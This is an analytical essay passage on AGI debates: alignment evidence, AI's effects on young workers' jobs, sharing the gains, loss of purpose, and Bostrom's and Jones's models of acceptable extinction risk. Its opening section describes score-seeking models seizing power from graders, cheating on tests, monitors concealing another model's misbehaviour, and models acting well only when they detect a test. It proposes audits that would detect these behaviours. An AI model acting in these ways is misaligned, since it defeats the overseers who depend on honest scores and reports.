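Pessimists can accept all the encouraging results and still doubt that they apply to a much stronger system. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people may get no second chance if their methods first fail on a superintelligence. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI* describes one way this could happen. A weak score-seeking model can only cheat on its test, but a strong one might find that the surest way to get a high score is to take power from the people who grade it. Monitoring could also fail if a model's attacks became too subtle for people to recognise even with AI help.

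This is a good reason for caution, since a weak model's failure to seize power is little evidence of what it would do if it could. But pessimists can also use it to dismiss any evidence against their view. If bad behaviour by today's models, such as the July attack, supports that view, then good behaviour, such as ten years without a similar attack, must count against it at least a little. Pessimists could consistently ignore both kinds of evidence, but they would then have to give up the July attack, one of their best examples.

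Successful predictions about stronger models should also count as evidence. Before training a new generation, researchers could publish a forecast of how well their alignment methods will work on it. If these forecasts were right for several generations, including models that outperform their overseers at most tasks, a sudden failure at the next step would be less plausible. It would still be possible, so pessimists should say in advance how many successes would change their minds. The study by Chen and colleagues is a modest start, because even a model 4.7 times as large as their small ones is far weaker than the best models.

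Evidence that people can read and correct a system's aims would be stronger, since Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion assumes that they can't. To test this, one team could train a hidden goal into a model, and another could try to find and remove it by examining the model's inner workings. If the second team kept succeeding as models became more capable, the pessimists' argument would be much weaker. If it succeeded with weak models but failed with more capable ones, optimists would have to explain why developers should continue.

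Optimists should change their minds if a model pursues the same hidden goal across unrelated tasks, or if a monitor knowingly hides misbehavior by the model it is checking. Barak believes careful monitoring would reveal a shift toward either behavior.

An independent follow-up to the July attack could test some of this now. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out whether agents would go further in other circumstances, what in their training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address those causes. The July investigation didn't address these questions. Outside researchers could give repaired models impossible tasks in a securely isolated copy of the original test, with other copies of the models as monitors, to see whether the models still cheat and whether the monitors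 report it. They would also need to vary the test enough that the models couldn't recognise it, since a model that behaves well only when it detects a test hasn't become safer.

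## Would the gains reach most people?

An AGI that did what its makers intended could still make a few people rich and leave the rest poor. Pessimists expect wages to fall towards the cost of machines that do the same work, and governments to neglect people whose work they no longer need. Nobody can observe this before AGI exists, but AI already does part of the work of many young office staff, and some countries have suddenly grown rich without depending on most people's work.

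### Young workers since ChatGPT

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million Americans a month. It compares occupations exposed to AI, meaning those in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as programming and customer service, with the rest. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from 15% a year earlier. The gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

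A 19% gap doesn't mean 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Suppose 100 young people were going to take exposed jobs and 100 were going to take other jobs. If ten from the first group become nurses instead of programmers, 90 people have exposed jobs and 110 have other jobs. The exposed group is then 18% smaller than the other, though all 200 people have jobs.

Moves like these may help explain why Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment. They examined American survey data for June, July and August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, and hadn't risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who said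 they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed, but it still hadn't risen significantly.

People changing occupations can't explain the whole gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by about 2% while every older age group gained. But the national survey covers too few people to measure small groups precisely, and the payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues take education into account. They don't claim that AI caused the gap.

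The main rival explanation is remote work. A new recruit learns a lot by sitting next to someone experienced, so a firm whose staff work from home may prefer people who already know the job. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work, taken separately, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When the analysis included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared. The New York Fed estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24.

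Timing supports this explanation for the early decline. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. But *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release in the American industries and states most exposed to AI, where employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters. An immediate drop is a little suspicious, because few firms had reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks.

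Remote work doesn't explain as well why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, or why it is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them. The two causes are also hard to separate, since work that someone can do from home on a computer is often work that AI can do. They may even be linked. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks that machines could read. Most likely, remote work began the decline and AI has added to it, though nobody has measured well how much.

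Employers expect AI to have a larger effect on hiring soon. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms. Of those who needed entry-level staff, 31% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, and 5.5% expected AI to increase it. The figures for experienced staff were 25% and 10%, although the researchers had predicted that AI would make experience more valuable. Some managers may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Among those whose firms had falling revenue and who expected it to keep falling, 42% expected AI to reduce entry-level hiring.

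In an experiment within the survey, managers were less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone when the work needed judgement and knowledge of context. This reluctance protects workers only while AI is worse than they are at such work.

### Why these figures can't settle the matter

Even a perfect measurement of AI's effects so far would be little help in predicting the effects of AGI. In the example from Korinek and Suh, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then collapse. An economist who measured wages when machines could do half the tasks would see them rising, and would see the same thing in an economy where people always kept some of the work.

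The same can happen within a single job. Suppose a translator spends nine hours drafting for every hour she spends checking. If AI takes over the drafting, she can check ten times as many documents, and she may earn more if enough customers want them. Once AI can also check them, nobody has to pay her more than the AI costs.

American horses went through something similar. Railways increased the demand for them, because horses still had to carry goods to and from the station. Someone who studied the question in 1900 could have concluded that engines were good for horses. The country had about 26 million horses and mules shortly before 1920. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the remaining work, and by 1960 about 3 million were left.

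For the same reason, the trouble young workers have had doesn't prove the pessimists right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer can still train as a nurse, but AGI with capable robots could do both jobs.

The labour share has fallen, but most of the American decline came before ChatGPT. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 53.8% of what American non-farm businesses produced in the third quarter of 2025, down from more than 60% in 2000 and the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The International Labour Organization put the world figure at 52.4% for 2024, 1.6 percentage points lower than in 2004.

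A falling share doesn't always mean falling pay, because

average pay = labour share × output per worker

If output per worker tripled while the labour share halved, average pay would rise by half. But pay would fall if the labour share shrank by a larger factor than output per worker grew. Something close to this happened in Britain two centuries ago.

### Sixty years of waiting

The economic historian Robert Allen calls the period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's factory workers in the 1840s. By Allen's figures, British output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose only 12%. At constant prices, a family that lived on £30 a year in 1780 would have had about £44 by 1840 if its wages had kept up with output. Instead it had about £34. Most of the difference went to the owners of capital.

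Wages then caught up. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the full 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and wages about 2.5-fold. Most of the gains therefore reached workers eventually, but many people lived and died during the pause.

Faster growth might shorten such a pause. If output per worker grew by 20% a year, it would rise by 44% in two years instead of 60 years. But people can't retrain, pass laws and build houses 30 times as fast, so wages might take much longer than two years to recover.

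The pause ended for a reason that may not apply to AGI. In Allen's account, the new machines made capital scarce, which raised profits. Owners invested those profits until there was enough capital to equip the workforce, and employers then bid up wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages can recover in a similar way, provided that some tasks still need people. If machines can do everything, investing in more of them increases the competition workers face.

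Nor did democracy end the pause. Wages were already rising well before 1867, when many working men in British towns first got the vote.

### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

States that depend on oil are a test of whether rulers share wealth that doesn't depend on most people's work. When Norway found its first big oil field in 1969, it already had strong unions, a competent civil service and more than 50 years of universal suffrage. It taxed oil profits heavily and saved much of the money in a public fund, which is now worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. Under its spending rule, the government can take about 3% of the fund a year, or more than $10,000 a person.

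Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the 1990s. Its president, Teodoro Obiang, has ruled since he seized power in a coup in 1979. Annual output per person had passed $10,000 by 2006, yet a household survey that year found that about three-quarters of the population lived in poverty.

Two countries are weak evidence, but the economists Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik found a similar pattern across many more in 2006. Natural resources slowed growth where institutions were weak but not where they were strong. If AGI affects countries the way oil does, its gains should spread most widely in those whose courts and elections can already restrain their leaders.

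But Norway still needs its workers. Most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, pay tax and can go on strike. So although Norway shows that good institutions can survive a windfall, it doesn't show that they could survive if human labour were no longer needed.

Qatar is closer to that test. Its rulers depend little on citizens' taxes or work, yet give them free health care, schooling and well-paid government jobs. But citizens are only around a tenth of the population, and the migrants who do most of the work get few of the benefits. This shows that rulers can be generous to people they don't need, though a person's share in Qatar depends much more on citizenship than on usefulness. The owners of AGI might be generous to all of humanity, or only to their own country.

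### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's cap on its early investors' returns was the best-known private promise to share the gains from AGI. Profits beyond 100 times their investment would go to the company's nonprofit parent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, written before the company abandoned the cap, called the arrangement about as socially responsible as an AI company could be. The post suggested that the nonprofit might have used the money for a basic income, though OpenAI had never made this clear.

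In October 2025 OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. Its investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. The foundation can get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors.

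Whether this was a worse deal for the public depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, all of it capped at 100 times, so that they would receive the first $1 trillion. Ignoring the foundation's right to extra shares, the two arrangements would give the nonprofit:

| Total payout | With the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
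| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The stake is better if OpenAI grows only as large as today's biggest companies, but the cap would have been far better in the case it was designed for, where AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history.

The cap limited investors' profits, and one investor quoted by Astral Codex Ten said that people were talking about a more traditional investment "so we're not capped on our upside". OpenAI dropped its promise of a cap after six years, before AGI had arrived or workers had lost their bargaining power. Pessimists can fairly ask how well companies would keep such promises once both had happened.

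Charity law preserved part of the nonprofit's control over OpenAI. The company had planned to end that control, but changed course after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states. Their power came from charity law and didn't depend on anyone threatening to strike.

### Shares, taxes and basic income

Governments could also own part of the AI industry directly. The owners of AI companies would have to sell or give up shares, and a legislature would usually have to provide the money. This is politically possible even in the United States, where the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. A stake in an AI company would probably cost much less before AGI than after it.

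Public ownership might also last longer than an annual payment, because a government that wanted to end it would have to take back property. Alaska's constitution, for example, protects a fund built from oil money, and a later law pays residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend from about $2,050 to about $1,020, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut, but the fund survived. Even in a democracy whose residents still worked, the dividend, which politicians could change, was much less secure than the protected fund.

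Taxes on capital need the continuing agreement of a legislature, and often of other countries. Astral Codex Ten explains why these taxes might be necessary even if nobody were poor. If AI manages everyone's savings equally well, all fortunes grow at the same rate, so someone who starts with 1,000 times as much as a neighbour stays 1,000 times as rich. Since nobody could earn a fortune by working, the gap might last for ever.

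A tax on wealth could slowly close the gap. If fortunes grew by 20% a year and the economy by 15%, a yearly wealth tax of 6% would slow the growth of fortunes to 12.8%, and they would halve relative to the economy in about 36 years. Voters and politicians now mostly reject such taxes. According to the essay, they may change their minds when the alternative is "immortal unemployed plutocrats lording it over them forever", and this outcome is fairly likely.

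Owners of AI companies could threaten to leave countries that tax them, though a gigawatt data centre is harder to move than money. Governments can prevent much of this by taxing companies at similar rates. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum corporate tax of 15%. But in January 2026, after pressure from the US government, the countries running the scheme agreed to exempt American multinationals, which include many of the largest AI companies, from its main rules.

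A basic income needs a legislative majority and funding. Giving each of about 270 million American adults $12,000 a year would cost $3.2 trillion annually, which is more than 60% of current federal tax revenue and roughly a tenth of national output. If the economy grew by 20% a year and the payment stayed the same, the cost would fall to less than 2% of output within ten years.

This makes the payment easier for owners to accept, but recipients would get a shrinking share of the economy. A payment fixed at 10% of output would grow sixfold over the same decade. But owners would have more reason to resist it, and recipients who no longer worked couldn't strike to defend it.

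The best time to agree on any of these measures is therefore while people still have bargaining power. Later, they would have to rely on whatever property, constitutional rights and votes they had left.

### Would voters put up with it?

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that a "permanent underclass" can't last while a country remains democratic. Few American politicians in either party believe in completely free markets, and dislike of AI is one of the rare things that unite their voters. If AI hurt most voters, he says, the government would have to respond. He wants it to plan in advance, because a policy made in anger would probably be worse.

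The pandemic provides some evidence that a democracy can support millions of people who aren't working. American unemployment rose to almost 15% in April 2020, but a divided Congress had already approved cheques for most adults and extra unemployment pay. The share of people in poverty, on the measure that counts government help, fell from about 12% in 2019 to 9% in 2020 and 8% in 2021. But AGI would require permanent support, and most of the pandemic help was temporary. By 2022, poverty was back above 12%.

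Voters might also act too late. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected it to affect their own job. If most voters expect mass unemployment to affect only other people, they may not demand a solution while they still have the most power.

Barak's argument also applies only to people who can vote where the wealth is. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. A Kenyan who loses her job to an American AI cannot vote in American elections, and her own government may have few AI companies to tax. Rich democracies have always shared far less with foreigners than with their own citizens. In 2024 they gave about 0.3% of their national income in official aid. If AGI made them ten times richer and they kept giving the same percentage, aid would grow tenfold. That could do a great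 deal of good, but recipients would have no way to make them give it.

The most serious objection is that AGI may weaken democracy, as Barak acknowledges. Legislatures and courts have been slower than the executive to adopt AI, so they may not be able to check a government that uses AI to act faster than they can. People with far more computing power than everyone else could also gain much more political influence. Carvalho thinks that rich countries built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions. If he is right, the public's power has come from the threat of revolt as well as from voting, and a government with robot police would have less reason to fear a revolt.

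Barak's argument is strong for the early years of AGI, when a government still relies on human soldiers, officials and taxpayers and so has good reasons to respect an election. It is weaker once machines have replaced all three. Voters could use those early years to secure property rights in AI and rules about whom it obeys. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the White House could ask developers to make their models side with the government over the company in a conflict. That would help stop a company from seizing power, but would make things worse if the government were seizing it.

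### What would decide it

Researchers could learn more from the present labour market by following people instead of occupations. This would show whether young people who would once have become programmers are earning almost as much elsewhere, in which case the 19% gap exaggerates the harm, or have moved into much worse jobs, which unemployment figures don't capture. Neither result would show what happens once there are no other jobs to move into.

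The most informative data would come from industries where AI can do almost every task. If pay there held up for years, and customers kept paying extra for human work, the theory that machines cap wages would look much weaker. If real pay across the economy fell for several years while output per worker grew quickly, optimists could still call it another Engels' pause, but they would have to explain what would end it.

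Promises to share the gains from AI will be tested when keeping them starts to cost money. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI will be worth watching because investors may want to dilute it as the company grows. A public fund would be a better test if it owned a large part of the AI industry and kept paying out after politicians or shareholders tried to stop it.

If a government spends more on people out of work as AI companies pay a growing share of its taxes, it is behaving more like Norway. If it cuts their support while it grows richer and needs fewer workers, the pessimists will have their best evidence yet, and voters may not have long to reverse the cuts.

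## What would count as a positive outcome, and how much risk is it worth?

Suppose AGI does what people intend, governments share the gains and nobody is poor. Many pessimists would still call this a loss, because nobody's effort would be needed. Some optimists think life after AGI could be so much longer and better that reaching it would be worth a serious risk of extinction. The pessimists' objection also affects how much risk is worth taking, because that depends on how good life would be if everything went well.

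### Comfort without purpose

A nurse gets more than pay from her job. Her patients need her, she has mastered a skill that took years to learn, and she has some say in how the ward runs. According to the argument from loss of purpose, AGI could take away all these other benefits while leaving her healthier and richer.

The loss could extend to her free time. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines do all the jobs, from deep redundancy, in which much leisure loses its point too. Someone who runs every morning to stay fit would have less reason to run if a pill worked as well.

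The philosopher John Danaher thinks jobs are bad for most people and getting worse, so most people would be better off without them. But in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) he worries that automation will also weaken the link between what people do and what happens in the world. If machines find cures and settle disputes, people can only enjoy the results.

Danaher considers whether people should merge with machines to keep up with them or devote themselves to games, crafts and other pursuits whose stakes they set themselves. He prefers the second remedy, and draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. A machine that plays better doesn't spoil the game. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, and chess is more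 popular than ever.

This answer addresses the loss of achievement well but the loss of being needed poorly, because nobody suffers if the golfer stays at home. In response to the second problem, Bostrom argues that people would still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake, and could give themselves or one another new purposes. Some old purposes would also survive, since a woman who promised to tend her grandmother's grave herself can't keep the promise by sending a robot.

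Häggström suspects that most readers will react to Bostrom's scenarios with "yuck". That reaction is some evidence of what people want now, but weaker evidence of whether the people in those scenarios would have good lives. Kaczynski had already rejected this kind of answer in his manifesto, where he called the pursuit of a goal merely to have one a "surrogate activity". He counted most scientific research as such an activity. By that standard, many people in industrial society already lack a real purpose, so AGI would take less from them than the argument suggests.

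Self-government is different, because people can share in plenty without giving it up. Voters could choose a country's aims and let machines work out how to achieve them. If voters found idleness empty, they could reserve nursing or teaching for people. A rival country might not follow, and patients might prefer a machine that makes fewer mistakes, so the reserved jobs could come to feel like a pretence. Still, a society that keeps real control over its machines has more options than a society without such machines. If it can't use those options, it has lost control or handed it to a few people, and the pessimist's complaint belongs to one of the other branches of the argument.

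### People who don't work now

Unemployment lowers people's satisfaction with their lives by more than the loss of income explains. Lucas and colleagues (2004) used 15 years of data on more than 24,000 Germans and found that people who had lost a job didn't, on average, fully recover their earlier satisfaction even after finding another.

Knabe and colleagues (2010) found that unemployed Germans were less satisfied with their lives than those with jobs, but felt about as good over an average day. They were sadder than employed people during similar activities, but spent more of the day on things they enjoyed. Someone who cares about moment-to-moment feelings could therefore find the study reassuring, while someone who cares about how people judge their lives could see it as a warning.

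Evidence from retirement suggests that much of the harm of unemployment comes from shame. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they were out of work both before and after. People who retired from a job showed little change. Retired people have a respectable reason not to work, and after AGI everyone would have one.

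Trials of basic income have been mostly encouraging, but they did not test life in a world with AGI. Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018. The recipients who answered a survey, fewer than a third of the total, rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 in the control group. In an American trial that began in 2020, 1,000 people on low incomes got $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group that got $50 a month. Their mental health improved in the first year, but the gains faded in the second.

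None of these people lived in a world where human work had lost its value. The unemployed had neighbours with jobs, the retired could look back on careers, and people in the trials knew the money would stop. AGI would remove the shame of unemployment and, in this branch, the poverty, so the unemployment figures may overstate the harm. But it would also remove the chance of being needed later, which even unemployed people have, so the retirement figures may understate it.

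### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that without superintelligence, about 170,000 people will go on dying every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with a fatal heart disease, who may die during the operation but isn't safe without it either. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

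Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, they would live for another 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average.

If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy as long as

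(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so the break-even risk is

x = 1 − 40 / 1,400 ≈ 97%

The result depends on superintelligence curing ageing. If it gave people only 20 extra years, so that they lived another 60 on average, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The break-even risk would also fall if medicine advanced enough without AGI to give people another 400 years, because they would then have much more to lose. In that case it would be 71%. The limited AI tools that Bengio and colleagues propose could therefore weaken the case for taking the risk, even if they never cured ageing completely.

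Bostrom doesn't claim that a 97% risk would be acceptable. His simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, and he later adds several factors it leaves out.

### What a year after AGI is worth

The quality of life after AGI is where the argument from loss of purpose enters the calculation. Let q be the worth of a year after AGI compared with a year now. The break-even risk becomes

x = 1 − 40 / (1,400 × q)

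If q is 2%, then 1,400 years count as only 28, which is fewer than the 40 that people already have. AGI would then be a mistake even if it carried no risk. A pessimist can therefore accept every optimistic estimate of the danger and still reject AGI by disputing the value of success.

But 2% is extremely low, since it implies that someone would give up 50 comfortable years without purpose for one ordinary year. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, most of whom would give up at most a month of their remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. Those patients evidently valued a year of poor health at more than nine-tenths of a healthy one. They were judging health rather than freedom or purpose, but the study suggests that people don't readily treat a diminished life as nearly worthless.

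The pessimist's position is much stronger if distant years count for less. Bostrom tests a discount rate of 3%, at which a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year now. His formulas then value the average remaining life at 18.2 years without AGI and 32.6 with it, which gives these break-even risks:

| Worth of a year after AGI | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
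| Twice a year now | 99% | 72% |
| The same as a year now | 97% | 44% |
| 70% of a year now | 96% | 20% |
| Half a year now | 94% | No risk is acceptable |
| 2% of a year now | No risk is acceptable | No risk is acceptable |

With discounting, a pessimist only needs to think that life without purpose is a little more than half as good as life now, which many people could believe. The 44% also depends on Bostrom's assumption that people face the same risk of death every year. If everyone were going to live exactly 40 more years, the figure would fall to about 28%.

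People disagree about whether to discount the future at all. Most people care less about their distant future, but a 30-year-old who ignores her old age usually regrets it. People may also value additional years less the more they already have, which Bostrom models separately. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. Someone who would take that bet only with at least a 90% chance of winning would still accept up to about a 42% risk of death for a life 35 times as long, if her preferences followed the type of curve he uses.

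### Waiting for a better surgeon

A patient can also postpone an operation in the hope that surgeons will improve. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, but people keep dying while they wait. The model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before AGI (1/40), m₁ is the yearly risk after it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the danger falls, about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year. If the danger is already lower than this, the model recommends launching at once. Without discounting, the formula gives these results:

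| Yearly fall in the danger | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. If progress is as slow as 1% a year, launching is the best option in the model even though it would more likely than not kill everyone, because most people alive would otherwise die before the danger fell much further.

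Bostrom's later models divide the wait into the time before anyone can build AGI and a deliberate pause afterwards. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. In another version, researchers keep testing the system, and whether it is launched depends on whether it passes.

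That plan requires a developer to stop when it has the most to gain by continuing, which is when the pessimists expect competition to be fiercest. Bostrom acknowledges that a pause by the leader alone could last only until its rivals caught up, and that current leads are a few months. He also lists many ways a longer pause could go wrong, such as driving the work underground or into the military, or becoming a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

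### Whose lives count

Every figure so far concerns people alive today. Bostrom openly limits his analysis to them and leaves future generations for later work. Häggström objects that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to study first, and fears that policymakers will take the results literally. Bostrom's earlier work made him one of the best-known advocates of giving great weight to people who don't yet exist.

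The acceptable risk in the timing formula depends heavily on this choice. Suppose the goal is humanity's survival, and that without superintelligence humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from causes such as war and engineered diseases. If we use that figure in place of an individual's yearly risk of death, and treat a successful launch as permanently safe, the acceptable launch risk drops from 19% to about 1% when the launch risk falls by 10% a year. If the launch risk started at 50%, people should wait about 38 years instead of nine, by which time about 60% of the people alive today would be dead. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes were 1%, the acceptable launch risk would be about 9%.

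Another of Bostrom's moral assumptions appears in a footnote, where he says his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch kills. His simplest model therefore gives a 97% chance that everyone dies the same score as the certain death of 97% of people, provided the survivors live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would approve of killing 97% of humanity to extend the lives of the rest. Yet if future generations matter at all, the certain deaths are the better outcome, because some people would be sure to survive and could have children. Bostrom could answer that choosing victims differs morally from allowing a risky technology to proceed, but then the calculation alone doesn't justify the launch.

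People alive today also have different interests. With 3% discounting and the same assumptions as before, someone who expects to live nine more years should accept a risk of up to 78%, while someone who expects to live 60 more should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom concludes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier. But the poor may not get the new medicine, and he mostly doesn't analyze who would benefit.

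Häggström raises the issue of consent, which Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Häggström admits that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks that at least a solid majority of the world's population agree. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000.

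A majority vote isn't the same as consent, since up to half the world could still face a risk it had rejected. Waiting wouldn't respect everyone's wishes either, because a dying woman who would have taken the gamble loses her only chance. Still, she would die of an illness that developers didn't cause, while a failed launch would kill people who had asked them to stop. Anyone who thinks that difference matters should demand much better odds than Bostrom's formulas require.

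### Growth against extinction

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones reaches more cautious conclusions in some versions of his model. He asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but could destroy it. In his main example, the AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained.

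In Jones's model, each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Another year is worth the risk as long as the extra consumption is worth more than 1% of the value of being alive. As people get richer, further consumption matters less to them relative to staying alive, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. Jones starts with a year of life worth about six times annual consumption, based on how much Americans pay to avoid deadly risks.

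How soon people reach that point depends on the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. With a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same benefit. With a curvature of 2, each doubling brings half as much benefit as the one before, and with a curvature of 3, a quarter as much.

| Curvature | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Chance of extinction |
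|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3-fold | 2% |

With a curvature of 1, people can always gain by getting richer, and they accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from six to seven, so nobody should accept a one-time extinction risk of more than one in seven, or 14%, for any amount of wealth.

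Longer life changes this result, because extra years are valuable even to someone who already has plenty to consume. If unlimited wealth came with a doubled lifespan, the value of a life would rise from six to 14, and the acceptable risk from 14% to 57%. Bostrom notes that the acceptable risk in Jones's model rises greatly if AI can reduce mortality. A cure for ageing could therefore justify a lot of risk even for people who already live comfortably, for whom faster growth alone justifies little. So Jones and Bostrom disagree less than their figures make it seem.

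Jones's assumption that people can stop using the AI is important, because stopping would be impossible after a loss of control. His model also has a single planner, so it leaves out the possibility that people would keep using the AI because they fear a rival will.

### What AI researchers expect

Both models require an estimate of the danger. The best-known come from a series of surveys led by Katja Grace, who ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her organisation published the latest results in September 2026, almost two years after collecting the answers.

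Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and that the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median doubled, while the mean rose by only about two points. The doubling may overstate the change in opinion, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a modest shift can move the median from 5% to 10%.

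Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Most researchers have thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In 2016, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes more likely than bad. But 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely good. Few researchers in either group seem to believe that a good outcome is impossible.

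A smaller poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 found a similar mixture of views. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and nearly half expected AI's overall effect on humanity to be positive. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of people who work with AI took a favourable view of its long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public.

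The 10% figure warrants caution. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to the latest survey replied, and those at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The answers also depend on the wording. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the extinction question itself makes the danger seem larger. Building AI also gives researchers little practice at predicting extinction.

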